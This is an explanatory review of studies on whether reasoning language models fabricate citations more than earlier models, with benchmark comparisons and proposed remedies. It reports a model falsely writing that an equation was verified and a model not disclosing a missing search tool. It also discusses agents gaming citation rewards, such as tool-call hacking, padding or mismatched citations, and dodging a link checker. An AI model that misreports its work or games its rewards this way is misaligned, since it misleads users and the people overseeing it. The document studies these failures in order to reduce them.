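Before reasoning models existed, newer models fabricated fewer citations than older ones. Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 fabricated 18%.

Later figures do not continue the trend. GPT-4o fabricated 20% of the citations that Linardon and colleagues checked in 2025. Models released in 2026 fabricated references in 35% of their responses to biomedical requests without web search. But these studies used different subjects, prompts and definitions, so comparing them can't show whether models got worse or whether reasoning was the cause.

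Few comparisons between reasoning models and earlier models keep most other factors the same. The most useful one suggests that reasoning reduces errors in OpenAI's models, makes no clear difference in DeepSeek's, and has less effect than web search.

### Tests of factual recall

The figures that look worst for reasoning models come from PersonQA, a set of questions about people with publicly available answers. OpenAI (2025) reported in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that o3 answered 33% of the questions wrongly and o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1.

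All three are reasoning models, however, so the results show that a later reasoning model can make more errors than an earlier one, but not whether reasoning models make more errors than ordinary ones. OpenAI also expected o4-mini to do worse because it is a smaller model with less knowledge.

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, allows a comparison between reasoning models and earlier ones. The GPT-5 system card reports that, without web access, GPT-4o answered 52% of the questions wrongly, compared with 46% for o3 and 40% for gpt-5-thinking. Both reasoning models did better than GPT-4o, but o3 did so by a small margin. OpenAI had reported an error rate of 51% for o3 four months earlier, and it notes that its figures for older models come from their latest versions.

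OpenAI also tested models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing switched on. A grading model with web access looked for factual errors. OpenAI published these results:

| Model | Reasoning model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | Yes | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
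| gpt-5-main | No | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | Yes | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

GPT-4o and o3 barely differ. The reasoning model gpt-5-thinking made less than half as many errors per claim as gpt-5-main, but the two are separate models and may differ in other ways too. The largest improvement in the table is from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, both of which reason. How a company trains a reasoning model therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the model reasons.

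People agreed with the grader on only 75% of the claims they checked. OpenAI's researchers inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did, so the true error rates are uncertain.

All of these tests measure facts, not citations, and a model can get a fact right while inventing the source.

### How abstention changes the ranking

On PersonQA, o1 answered 47% of the questions correctly and 16% incorrectly, while o3 answered 59% correctly and 33% incorrectly. The models presumably declined to answer the rest, which was 37% for o1 and 8% for o3. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, and said that explaining the results would take more research.

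A benchmark has to decide how to score a model that declines. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use two measures for this. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and their benchmark has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no tools, and their instructions say that declining is better than answering wrongly. A grading model sorts the answers into correct, partly correct, wrong and declined. The two measures are

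hallucination rate = wrong / (partly correct + wrong + declined)

index = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

The first shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give a fully correct one. The second subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. On PersonQA, assuming no partly correct answers, the two measures rank the models differently:

| Model | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions answered | Hallucination rate | Index |
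|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 16% | 25% | 30% | 31 |
| o3 | 33% | 36% | 80% | 26 |
| o4-mini | 48% | 57% | 75% | −12 |

The rate for o3 is twice o1's when measured over all questions, but less than one and a half times o1's when measured over only the questions answered. o3 has the worst hallucination rate of the three because it almost never declined to answer. It scores nearly as well as o1 on the index because its extra correct answers offset most of its extra errors.

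The same thing happens on AA-Omniscience itself. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered 39% of questions correctly, tied for the highest share at the benchmark's launch, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%. Leaving aside partly correct answers, GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all questions and Haiku on 22%. Haiku made fewer errors because it declined to answer more often. The answers it did give were no more reliable than GPT-5's, with 58% of them wrong compared with 56% for GPT-5.

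One weakness of the index is that a model that declined every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

Llama 3.1 405B, a non-reasoning model that Meta released in 2024, scored better on the index than Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer reasoning model. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a model's general ability is a poor predictor of its factual reliability.

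### Switching reasoning on and off

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested cited answers and ran some models both with and without reasoning. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The research questions come from papers published by 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text.

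For law, research and medicine, an automated judge checks up to five cited claims from each answer. It searches the web and reads the full text of sources, including PDFs, to determine whether the reference exists with the details given and whether the source supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either test. Programming answers rarely have citations, so the judge checks them for software packages or functions that don't exist and marks the whole answer as hallucinated if it finds one.

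To save money, the researchers used 100 opening questions from each of the three subjects with citations, which gave at most 1,500 claims per model and subject. They used all 200 programming questions. The table shows the percentage of hallucinated claims, or of hallucinated answers for programming:

| Model | Reasoning | Search | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
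| GPT-5 | Off | Off | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5 | On | Off | 46.9 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 41.2 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | Off | 46.4 | 79.4 | 72.7 | 36.8 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | Off | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | On | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Off | Off | 56.4 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | On | Off | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
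| Claude Opus 4.5 | Default | Off | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Default | On | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Reasoning lowered the average by seven points for GPT-5 and five for GPT-5.2. It made no meaningful difference for DeepSeek-V3.2, which did slightly better on the three subjects with citations and worse on programming. GPT-5.2 improved mainly on legal questions and did slightly worse on medical ones.

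These percentages are far higher than the rates of fabricated citations because most of the failures are citations to real sources that do not support the claim. The best evidence on how reasoning affects references alone is a count of incorrect references in the models' first answers to research questions. With reasoning on, the count fell from 299 to 223 for GPT-5 and from 166 to 152 for GPT-5.2, but rose from 331 to 433 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Part of each change may come from how many references the model gave rather than how accurate they were.

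"Incorrect" also covers more than invented references. Under its instructions for legal citations, the judge should reject a reference if any detail is wrong, even when the case is real. But it should excuse a citation it can't check because the page returns an error, including a 404, so an invented web address could go undetected.

The judge seems reliable otherwise. Two people annotated more than 120 claims from research answers, and the judge matched their agreed verdict on 97% of references and 88% of judgments about support. The two people agreed with each other at similar rates, 94% and 93%.

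### More reasoning and longer answers

Fan and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning on the legal questions:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Claims checked | Distinct references | Hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 1,267 | 647 | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 1,449 | 798 | 28.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 1,472 | 882 | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 1,477 | 920 | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 1,184 | 734 | 46.2% |
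| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 1,389 | 895 | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 1,454 | 1,073 | 44.8% |

GPT-5.2's error rate was at least 13 points lower with any reasoning than with none, a drop too large for chance to be a likely explanation. Increasing the reasoning effort from low to medium to high had no consistent effect. The differences between those levels could partly be chance, because each conversation supplies up to 15 claims and errors in the same conversation tend to occur together. If the similarity between claims in a conversation (r in the earlier formula for clustered citations) were 0.2, the margin of error on each rate would be almost five points.

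Claude cited more at high effort than at low effort, but its error rate hardly changed. About 651 of the checked claims in its legal answers were hallucinated at high effort, compared with about 547 at low effort. The real increase is probably larger, since the judge checks at most five claims per answer, however long the answer is.

This limit makes the error rates easier to compare, because a model can't change its score much just by writing more. But it also hides the extra errors that longer answers can contain.

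### What the switch leaves out

OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 to reason, and that training may have changed how readily the model guesses, even when reasoning is switched off. HalluHard therefore shows the effect of writing out reasoning before an answer, but not the effect of training a model to reason.

There is some evidence that training models to reason can make them less likely to decline to answer. Fan and colleagues cite two studies on this. Song and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions, and Kirichenko and colleagues, who developed AbstentionBench, found that adding reasoning reduced abstention.

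Fan and colleagues found mixed results when they asked models 350 short questions, some about invented things and others about real but obscure ones. One question asked who wrote "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials", a paper that doesn't exist. Another asked for the DOI of a real paper with six citations. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 declined to answer significantly more often, especially on obscure topics, while DeepSeek's model tended to decline less often.

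The models were more likely to decline questions about invented works than about obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure works appear in the training text just enough to prompt a guess, while invented works don't appear at all. This resembles Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can suppress a model's default of declining to answer. The result also suggests that the risk of fabrication is greatest when users ask for little-known papers on real topics, which is a normal part of research.

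Mistakes can also persist through a conversation. In the subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose from the first answer to the third. Depending on the model, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers to research questions came up again later. The researchers think models build on their earlier mistakes because each new answer is based on the whole conversation so far. A research agent that works in many steps could have the same problem.

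### Search matters more than reasoning

Web search had a much larger effect on references than reasoning did. On research questions, search reduced the share of claims with an incorrect reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning on, and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Search did less to ensure that cited sources supported the claims. The share of unsupported claims fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude. Part of Claude's advantage may come from its choice of sources. It cited many more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models could not open directly. However, with search, Claude's error rate rose slightly on programming questions, and GPT-5.2's rose slightly on legal questions.

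HalluHard does not include GPT-5.2 with search on and reasoning off, so it can't show whether reasoning increases or reduces fabrication once a model can search. That is the most relevant comparison for research agents.

Other studies allow only rough comparisons. In tests by Du and colleagues, Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro had about half the citation accuracy of Sonar Pro, which suggests that reasoning hurt. In Rao and colleagues' data, OpenAI's deep research agent, which ran on a reasoning model, had a lower rate of hallucinated URLs than four of the company's ordinary models with search, which suggests that reasoning helped. But Du and colleagues measured whether cited sources supported the claims, rather than whether the sources existed, and the products in both comparisons differ in more than reasoning.

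### Model size and generation

Many comparisons of reasoning models with earlier models mainly reflect other differences between them, such as size. In HalluHard, the average error rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5, all with minimal or no reasoning. It also fell from Claude Haiku 4.5 (79.5%) to Sonnet 4.5 (65.6%) and Opus 4.5 (60.0%). A small reasoning model can therefore do worse than a large non-reasoning one, which helps to explain o4-mini's poor result on PersonQA.

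Newer models also do better than older ones without reasoning. With reasoning off, the average fell by 13 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, almost twice the improvement from switching reasoning on in GPT-5. GPT-5.2 has more recent training data, but this probably explains little of the difference in research and medicine, where the questions come from material published by 2023.

### Why GPT-5.5 improved per claim but not per response

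A newer model can make more accurate claims without giving many more error-free answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those by GPT-5.4, but its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

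Suppose that GPT-5.4 made ten claims per response and that each had a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The share of responses with at least one error would then be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

If the 23% refers to the error rate per claim, that rate would now be 7.7%. With ten claims per response, 55% of responses would contain an error, 15% fewer than before. With 12.5 claims, 63% would contain one, only 3% fewer than before. A quarter more claims would therefore cancel most of the improvement, and the average number of errors per response would fall only from 1.0 to 0.96.

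If a new agent fabricates citations at a 23% lower rate than its predecessor but cites 25% more sources, its reports will be about as likely as its predecessor's to contain a fabricated citation.

GPT-5.5 may also be more likely to guess when it lacks the answer, according to an Artificial Analysis description reported by the newsletter writer karozieminski.

### System cards from 2026

OpenAI has continued to test new models on conversations that users flagged. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the specific error a user had flagged significantly less often. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol. The improvement was greatest when the models reasoned very little, so longer chains of thought cannot explain all of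 the progress.

The flagged conversations are hard cases, and OpenAI warns that error rates on them are much higher than in normal use. The test may also make new models look better than they are, because it consists of questions that older models failed.

The hallucination sections in these three cards do not give a rate for citations. The October 2026 update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also lists the user-flagged conversations as its only hallucination test. The cards do contain some evidence on related behavior:

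- **Calculator hacking:** OpenAI found none in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol's use in ChatGPT.
- **Invented results:** OpenAI saw GPT-5.6 Sol fabricate research results during internal coding work. In one case, it edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was false.
- **Missing search tool:** When a task needed search but the tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to tell the user ten times as often as Astra did, with both at maximum reasoning effort.

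The last result is the most relevant to fabricated citations, since a model that does not disclose a failed search may also supply sources from memory. But the test measures whether the model discloses the problem, not whether it invents a source.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, also includes an "internal hallucination benchmark", on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. The benchmark probably measures how often a model misstates its own capabilities, rather than factual errors. OpenAI lists it under alignment and says elsewhere in the post that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities, which matches the ratio of the two scores.

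The published scores also changed repeatedly. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, a Fortune article by Forlini (2026), compares archived copies of the post. Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day, and Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI attributed the changes to fixes meant to give its best estimate of each model's performance. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items.

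Anthropic's results also concern facts. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves about 27% wrong. The model also answered 70.8% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, compared with a best score of 39% when the benchmark launched in November 2025. Models have learned many more facts, which should help them recall real references. But a higher score for correct answers doesn't show what a model does when it can't recall a reference.

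### Comparisons that can separate the effects

Each possible cause needs a different comparison:

| Effect | Comparison that isolates it | Closest existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing out reasoning | The same model with reasoning on and off | HalluHard, without search |
| Training to reason | Versions of one model from before and after the training | Studies of abstention, not citations |
| Search | The same model with search on and off | HalluHard, with reasoning on for GPT-5.2 |
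| Model size | Models of one family with the same settings | HalluHard, with small differences in reasoning settings |
| Answer length | Error rates per claim and per response, from the same responses | GPT-5.5, for facts |
| Abstention | Separate counts of correct, wrong and declined answers | AA-Omniscience, for facts |

One experiment could cover most of these for citations. Researchers would give a single model the same requests under all four combinations of reasoning on or off and search on or off. They would let the model decline, count every reference it gave, and check separately whether each one exists and whether it supports the claim. To study training as well, they would need earlier versions of the model, which companies rarely release. Højmark and colleagues had access to earlier versions of o3, so a developer could run this study.

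The experiment would have to be large, because fabrication is fairly rare when models can search. If reasoning lowered the rate from 6% to 4%, researchers would need about 1,900 independent references per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each answer had 20 references and r were 0.15, they would need about 7,200 references, or 360 answers, per condition. Using the same requests in every condition would reduce that number. HalluHard used only 100 opening questions in each subject with citations, so it could easily have failed to detect a difference of this size even if it had included the missing condition.

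## Ways to reduce fabricated citations

Web search prevents most invented references. Developers can reduce the rest when they train a model, when their software turns the model's citations into links, and after the model has written a draft.

### Training models to abstain

A grader that never checks whether references exist doesn't penalize a model for inventing them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* tested which answers such a grader would score highly, using a scoring program that learned only from visible features of the citations. The program scored answers from post-trained models higher than answers from base models 86% of the time, and further analysis showed that it was rewarding the number of citations.

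The study also asked 12 open models, three of them base models, 900 questions on law, science and medicine. When the prompt asked for at least two academic citations, an estimated 74% of the post-trained models' answers contained a citation that was fabricated or did not support the claim, up from 34% with a neutral prompt. When the prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, the rate was about 28 percentage points lower than when it asked for citations. Users who insist on references may therefore get more fabricated citations.

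Telling the models that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing reduced the share of answers containing a citation from 68% under the neutral prompt to 32%. This should lead to fewer invented references, but it may also remove some real ones.

These results fit the idea that training rewards fabrication, but the models may have just been following instructions. To test this idea, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes. OpenAI reduced deceptive responses by rewarding GPT-5 for admitting failure, but not all of the gain lasted in later models, and OpenAI's tests did not measure citations.

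### Rewarding citations that check out

Developers can also reward an agent directly for good citations. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes such a reward for a research agent. Software stores every retrieved snippet under an ID, and the agent cites those IDs. Part of the reward is the share of cited IDs that exist in the store. If a report cites 20 different IDs and 18 exist, this part is 0.9.

The other part comes from a language model acting as judge. For each cited claim, the judge gives 1, 0.5 or 0 points for how fully the snippets support it and decides whether the snippets are relevant. For each uncited claim, it decides whether a citation was needed.

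An agent could raise this reward without doing better research. It could leave out difficult claims and keep only claims that a snippet states almost word for word, or it could write a claim from memory and then attach a snippet that happens to match. A report with no citations scores zero on the part of the reward for valid IDs, so the agent also has a reason to cite something even when its searches found nothing suitable.

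Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, encountered some of these problems in practice. They trained search agents on puzzles that require a chain of about ten facts. The agent gets credit for a fact only if its answer names the people or things involved, the text of its cited pages supports the fact, and the fact connects to the final answer through other supported facts. The reward is

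reward = 0.7 × C + 0.3 × C × F

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. F is the share of facts that earned credit, divided by the best share among the agent's attempts at the same question. A correct guess with no supported facts earns 0.7, and a wrong answer earns nothing however well the agent cites.

Training on correct answers alone made the larger of two agents cite less. On a set of solved questions, the number of pages it cited per answer fell from 3.8 to 3.5, and the number of supported facts fell from 6.2 to 5.3. When trained with the citation reward, it cited 4.3 pages and supported 6.6 facts. It also answered 24.8% of BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 18.9% for the agent trained on correct answers alone.

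When computing the reward, Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 cited pages per answer, because an agent could otherwise collect points by citing huge numbers of pages. When they dropped the rule that facts must connect to the answer, the smaller agent learned to name things that fit isolated facts but were unrelated to its answer. Its accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. Raising the weight of the citation part of the reward from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered accuracy on all four of their tests.

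Their reward still leaves some bad citations unpenalized. The judge receives the text of all the cited pages together, so an agent can cite the wrong page for a claim without penalty if another cited page supports that claim. An invented address adds no text and earns no reward, but it isn't penalized either. The reward in *DR Tulu* penalizes an ID that is not in the store, because it lowers the share of valid IDs.

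An agent can also learn to search and then ignore the results. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking. In its training method, the agent must state after each search whether the results were useful and, if so, give the IDs of the ones it is using. The agent gains a point if the IDs exist and fit its verdict, and loses a point otherwise. The training software also replaces some cited passages with unrelated text. If the agent relied on the original passages, its confidence that the results were useful should fall, and the reward depends on how far it falls.

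On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the agent trained with these rewards answered 78% correctly, compared with 67% for an agent with the same tools but without the rewards. But replacing the passages tests only the agent's judgment of them. An agent could judge every passage honestly and still answer from memory.

Both papers mainly measure correct answers, so they do not show how far either reward reduces fabricated citations.

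### Citing by passage number

A more direct remedy is to stop the model from writing addresses at all:

1. The software saves each search result with a number, its address, its title and its text.
2. The model sees the numbered passages and cites a claim by writing only the number, such as [7].
3. The software looks up the number, inserts the stored address and title, and rejects any number that is not on the list.

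If Moreau and Lindgren's paper is not among the numbered results, the model has no number to cite it by. Rao and colleagues note that systems that retrieve from a known collection cannot invent a URL, and neither could WebGPT, an early OpenAI browsing model that collected references only from pages it had visited. They propose limiting current agents to visited pages in the same way. But an agent could then not cite a well-known paper that it remembers correctly but has not opened.

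Anthropic's Citations API, which Onweller and colleagues mention, returns each citation as structured data pointing to the exact characters in a source document. The search tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also return a list of the sources they found, so a developer can delete any link in an answer that is not on the list. The results of Amani and colleagues suggest that this would remove at most about 5% of links, probably including some correct ones.

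A valid citation number means only that the search tool returned a result. The model can still choose the wrong number and cite a real page that does not support the claim, as in Khan and Bhuyan's Joker example. The search index may also list a page that has since disappeared.

Requiring a model to cite pages by number does not prevent errors in the text around the citation. The model can write "Moreau and Lindgren found" and attach the number of a page written by someone else. It can also copy an invented reference from a real page's bibliography and put that page's number beside it. In systems with several agents, the numbers can get lost when one agent condenses its notes for the next.

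### Citing while writing or afterwards

A system can insert citation numbers as it writes or add them to a finished draft. According to *C²-Cite* (2026), citing while writing takes a single pass but depends on the model handling the citation format correctly. Tracing sources afterwards takes extra computation but works with models that have no special training.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four datasets, mostly with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The fairest comparison is between the versions that used ordinary retrieval:

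| Dataset | Correctness, while writing | Correctness, afterwards | Coverage, while writing | Coverage, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 31.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16.7% | 9.3% | 57.7% | 78.0% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2% | 27.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 76.9% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 75.4% |

Adding citations after writing the answer gave higher coverage than citing while writing on all four datasets, but lower correctness on three. Coverage is the share of expected sources that appear in the answer, and correctness here combines precision and recall. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where precision matters most.

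That recommendation relies heavily on coverage, which is hard to interpret because the paper defines it in nearly the same way as recall, yet reports 62.0% coverage and 27.7% recall for citations added afterwards on ALCE. The paper also calls retrieval the main source of improvement for both approaches, but on ALCE the correctness of citations added afterwards was lower with retrieval (34.0%) than without it (88.1%).

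The human ratings are weak evidence of how often models fabricate citations. The hallucination rates, 41% for citing while writing and 37% for citing afterwards, are the share of responses that reviewers flagged, not the share of citations. A response also counted as hallucinated if it cited a real source outside the dataset's own list, so the rate of invented sources could be much lower.

When a system adds citations to a finished text, their accuracy depends heavily on the method. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) has a model reconstruct the text step by step from source sentences, which shows where each sentence could have come from. This method scored 47.4 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and recall for individual sentences, compared with 7.8 for simply prompting a model to add the citations.

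### Giving the model a link checker

Rao and colleagues tested whether models can repair their own links. They gave three models 435 ExpertQA questions and access to urlhealth, their link checker. The models could check their links, replace the bad ones and check again. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could search and check links in the same turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its answer first and checked the links in a separate turn, because Google's software did not allow both tools at once.

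| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-resolving links without the checker | 16.0% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Non-resolving links with the checker | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Links the checker could not classify | 19.7% | 10.3% | 20.2% |
| Links proposed per question | 11.1 | 9.7 | 18.4 |
| Median rounds of correction | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The improvement is large, but the exact figures are uncertain. For GPT-5.1, a breakdown in the same paper lists 0.6% of links as stale and 1.8% as hallucinated, so 2.4% do not resolve, rather than 0.6%. The breakdown may include links that the model proposed and later dropped, and the original 16.0% may cover a different kind of link.

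Some of the unclassified links must be dead too. In Rao and colleagues' browser test, the rate of dead links ranged from 8.5% for Claude to 13.5% for Gemini. At those rates, dead links among the unclassified ones make up another 1.4 to 2.2% of each model's total.

A model could also get around the checker by citing sites that block automated requests, where the checker can't reject an invented address. There is no sign that this happened, since about 18% of all links were unclassified with the checker and 20% without it.

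The tool helped GPT-5-nano, a weaker model, much less. The model called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had rejected. In its final answers, 7.5% of links were still not live, and 48 hallucinated URLs remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. Developers could avoid this by running the check outside the model and deleting every link that fails. The tool is 83 lines of code and doesn't need a language model.

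Rao and colleagues did not report whether the new pages supported the claims, so the experiment does not show whether the models found better sources or only live ones. If a link to Moreau and Lindgren's paper fails, the model might find the paper's correct address or another study with the same result. It might also cite any live page about cycling, or delete the citation and keep the claim. All of these lower the rate of dead links, but only the first two help the reader. Onweller and colleagues found that working links often lead to pages that don't support the claim, so a link check alone is weak evidence of quality. A follow-up study could take the claims whose links changed and check whether the old and new sources support them.

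### Finding a paper that fits the claim

A checker can also start from a claim and look for the paper it should cite. The agent in *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) receives a passage with its citation removed and searches Semantic Scholar for the missing paper. It can search titles and abstracts, search the full text of papers for phrases, and request the sentences around the passage.

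The searches matter because models check citations poorly without them. When Choi and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the abstracts, it accepted 16 to 17% of correct citations, and with the full text it accepted 36 to 38%. It accepted no incorrect citations, but a checker this strict would flag most citations in an accurate bibliography.

CiteGuard, running on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, found the paper originally cited 68.1% of the time on CiteME, a set of 130 passages from computer science papers. People found it 69.2% of the time. Much of that success comes from the model, since CiteGuard scored 45.1% with GPT-4o. That was still ten points above an earlier agent that used GPT-4o with fewer kinds of search.

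People also miss almost a third of these papers, partly because several papers can fit the same sentence. The DeepSeek-R1 version scored 71.6% when alternatives that human reviewers considered suitable were also accepted. So if CiteGuard suggests a different paper from the one cited, the original citation may still be correct.

The results outside computer science are weaker. With the model Kimi-K2, CiteGuard scored 59.7% on CiteME but 28.3% on 20 biomedical passages. The earlier agent scored 26.6% on the same passages, a difference of about a third of one passage. CiteGuard also depends on what Semantic Scholar contains. When it instead searched arXiv, which offers fewer search functions, its score on CiteME fell from 68.1% to 43.1%.

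Cost is not a major obstacle. Checking one citation costs about half a cent with DeepSeek-R1 and 12 cents with GPT-4o, so a report with 40 citations costs between $0.20 and $4.80 to check. Smaller models could make this cheaper. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a model with 4 billion parameters to search in the same environment and rewards it for choosing the paper that the original author cited. The model must choose from papers it has retrieved, so it can't invent one. But it gets no reward for choosing other suitable papers, so it may learn to reject good alternatives.

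CiteGuard looks for a suitable paper but does not check whether the cited one exists, so it works best alongside an existence check. It could also make a false claim look better supported. If an agent invented both the 40% figure and its source, replacing the source with a real paper on cycle lanes would remove the most obvious sign that something was wrong.

### What a reader can check in a few minutes

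Many people who intend to check references do not. Rao and colleagues cite a survey by Xu and colleagues in which 87% of researchers said they always verify AI-generated citations, yet 42% copied reference entries without checking them. A short check can still catch many of the worst errors:

1. Choose the citations that the main conclusion depends on. Add a few on obscure or very recent topics and some from the end of any long list, where the model may have run out of real papers.
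2. Open each link and compare the title and first author with the reference. A working link to a different work is as serious a warning as a dead one.
3. If the link fails or there is none, search for the exact title in quotation marks and look for the publisher's own record. For a US court decision, use a case-law database such as CourtListener, because academic indexes do not cover case law.
4. Search the page for the number or key phrase in the claim and read the paragraph around it. If only the abstract is available, treat the claim as unconfirmed unless the abstract states it.
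5. If the work can't be found, look for another source or drop the claim. Don't rely on a model's verdict on whether the reference is real.

A spot check can miss fabricated citations. If 10% of a long report's citations are fabricated, a reader who checks five at random has a 59% chance of missing them all (0.9⁵). Checking 20 reduces that chance to 12%. Anyone responsible for the whole report has to check every citation.
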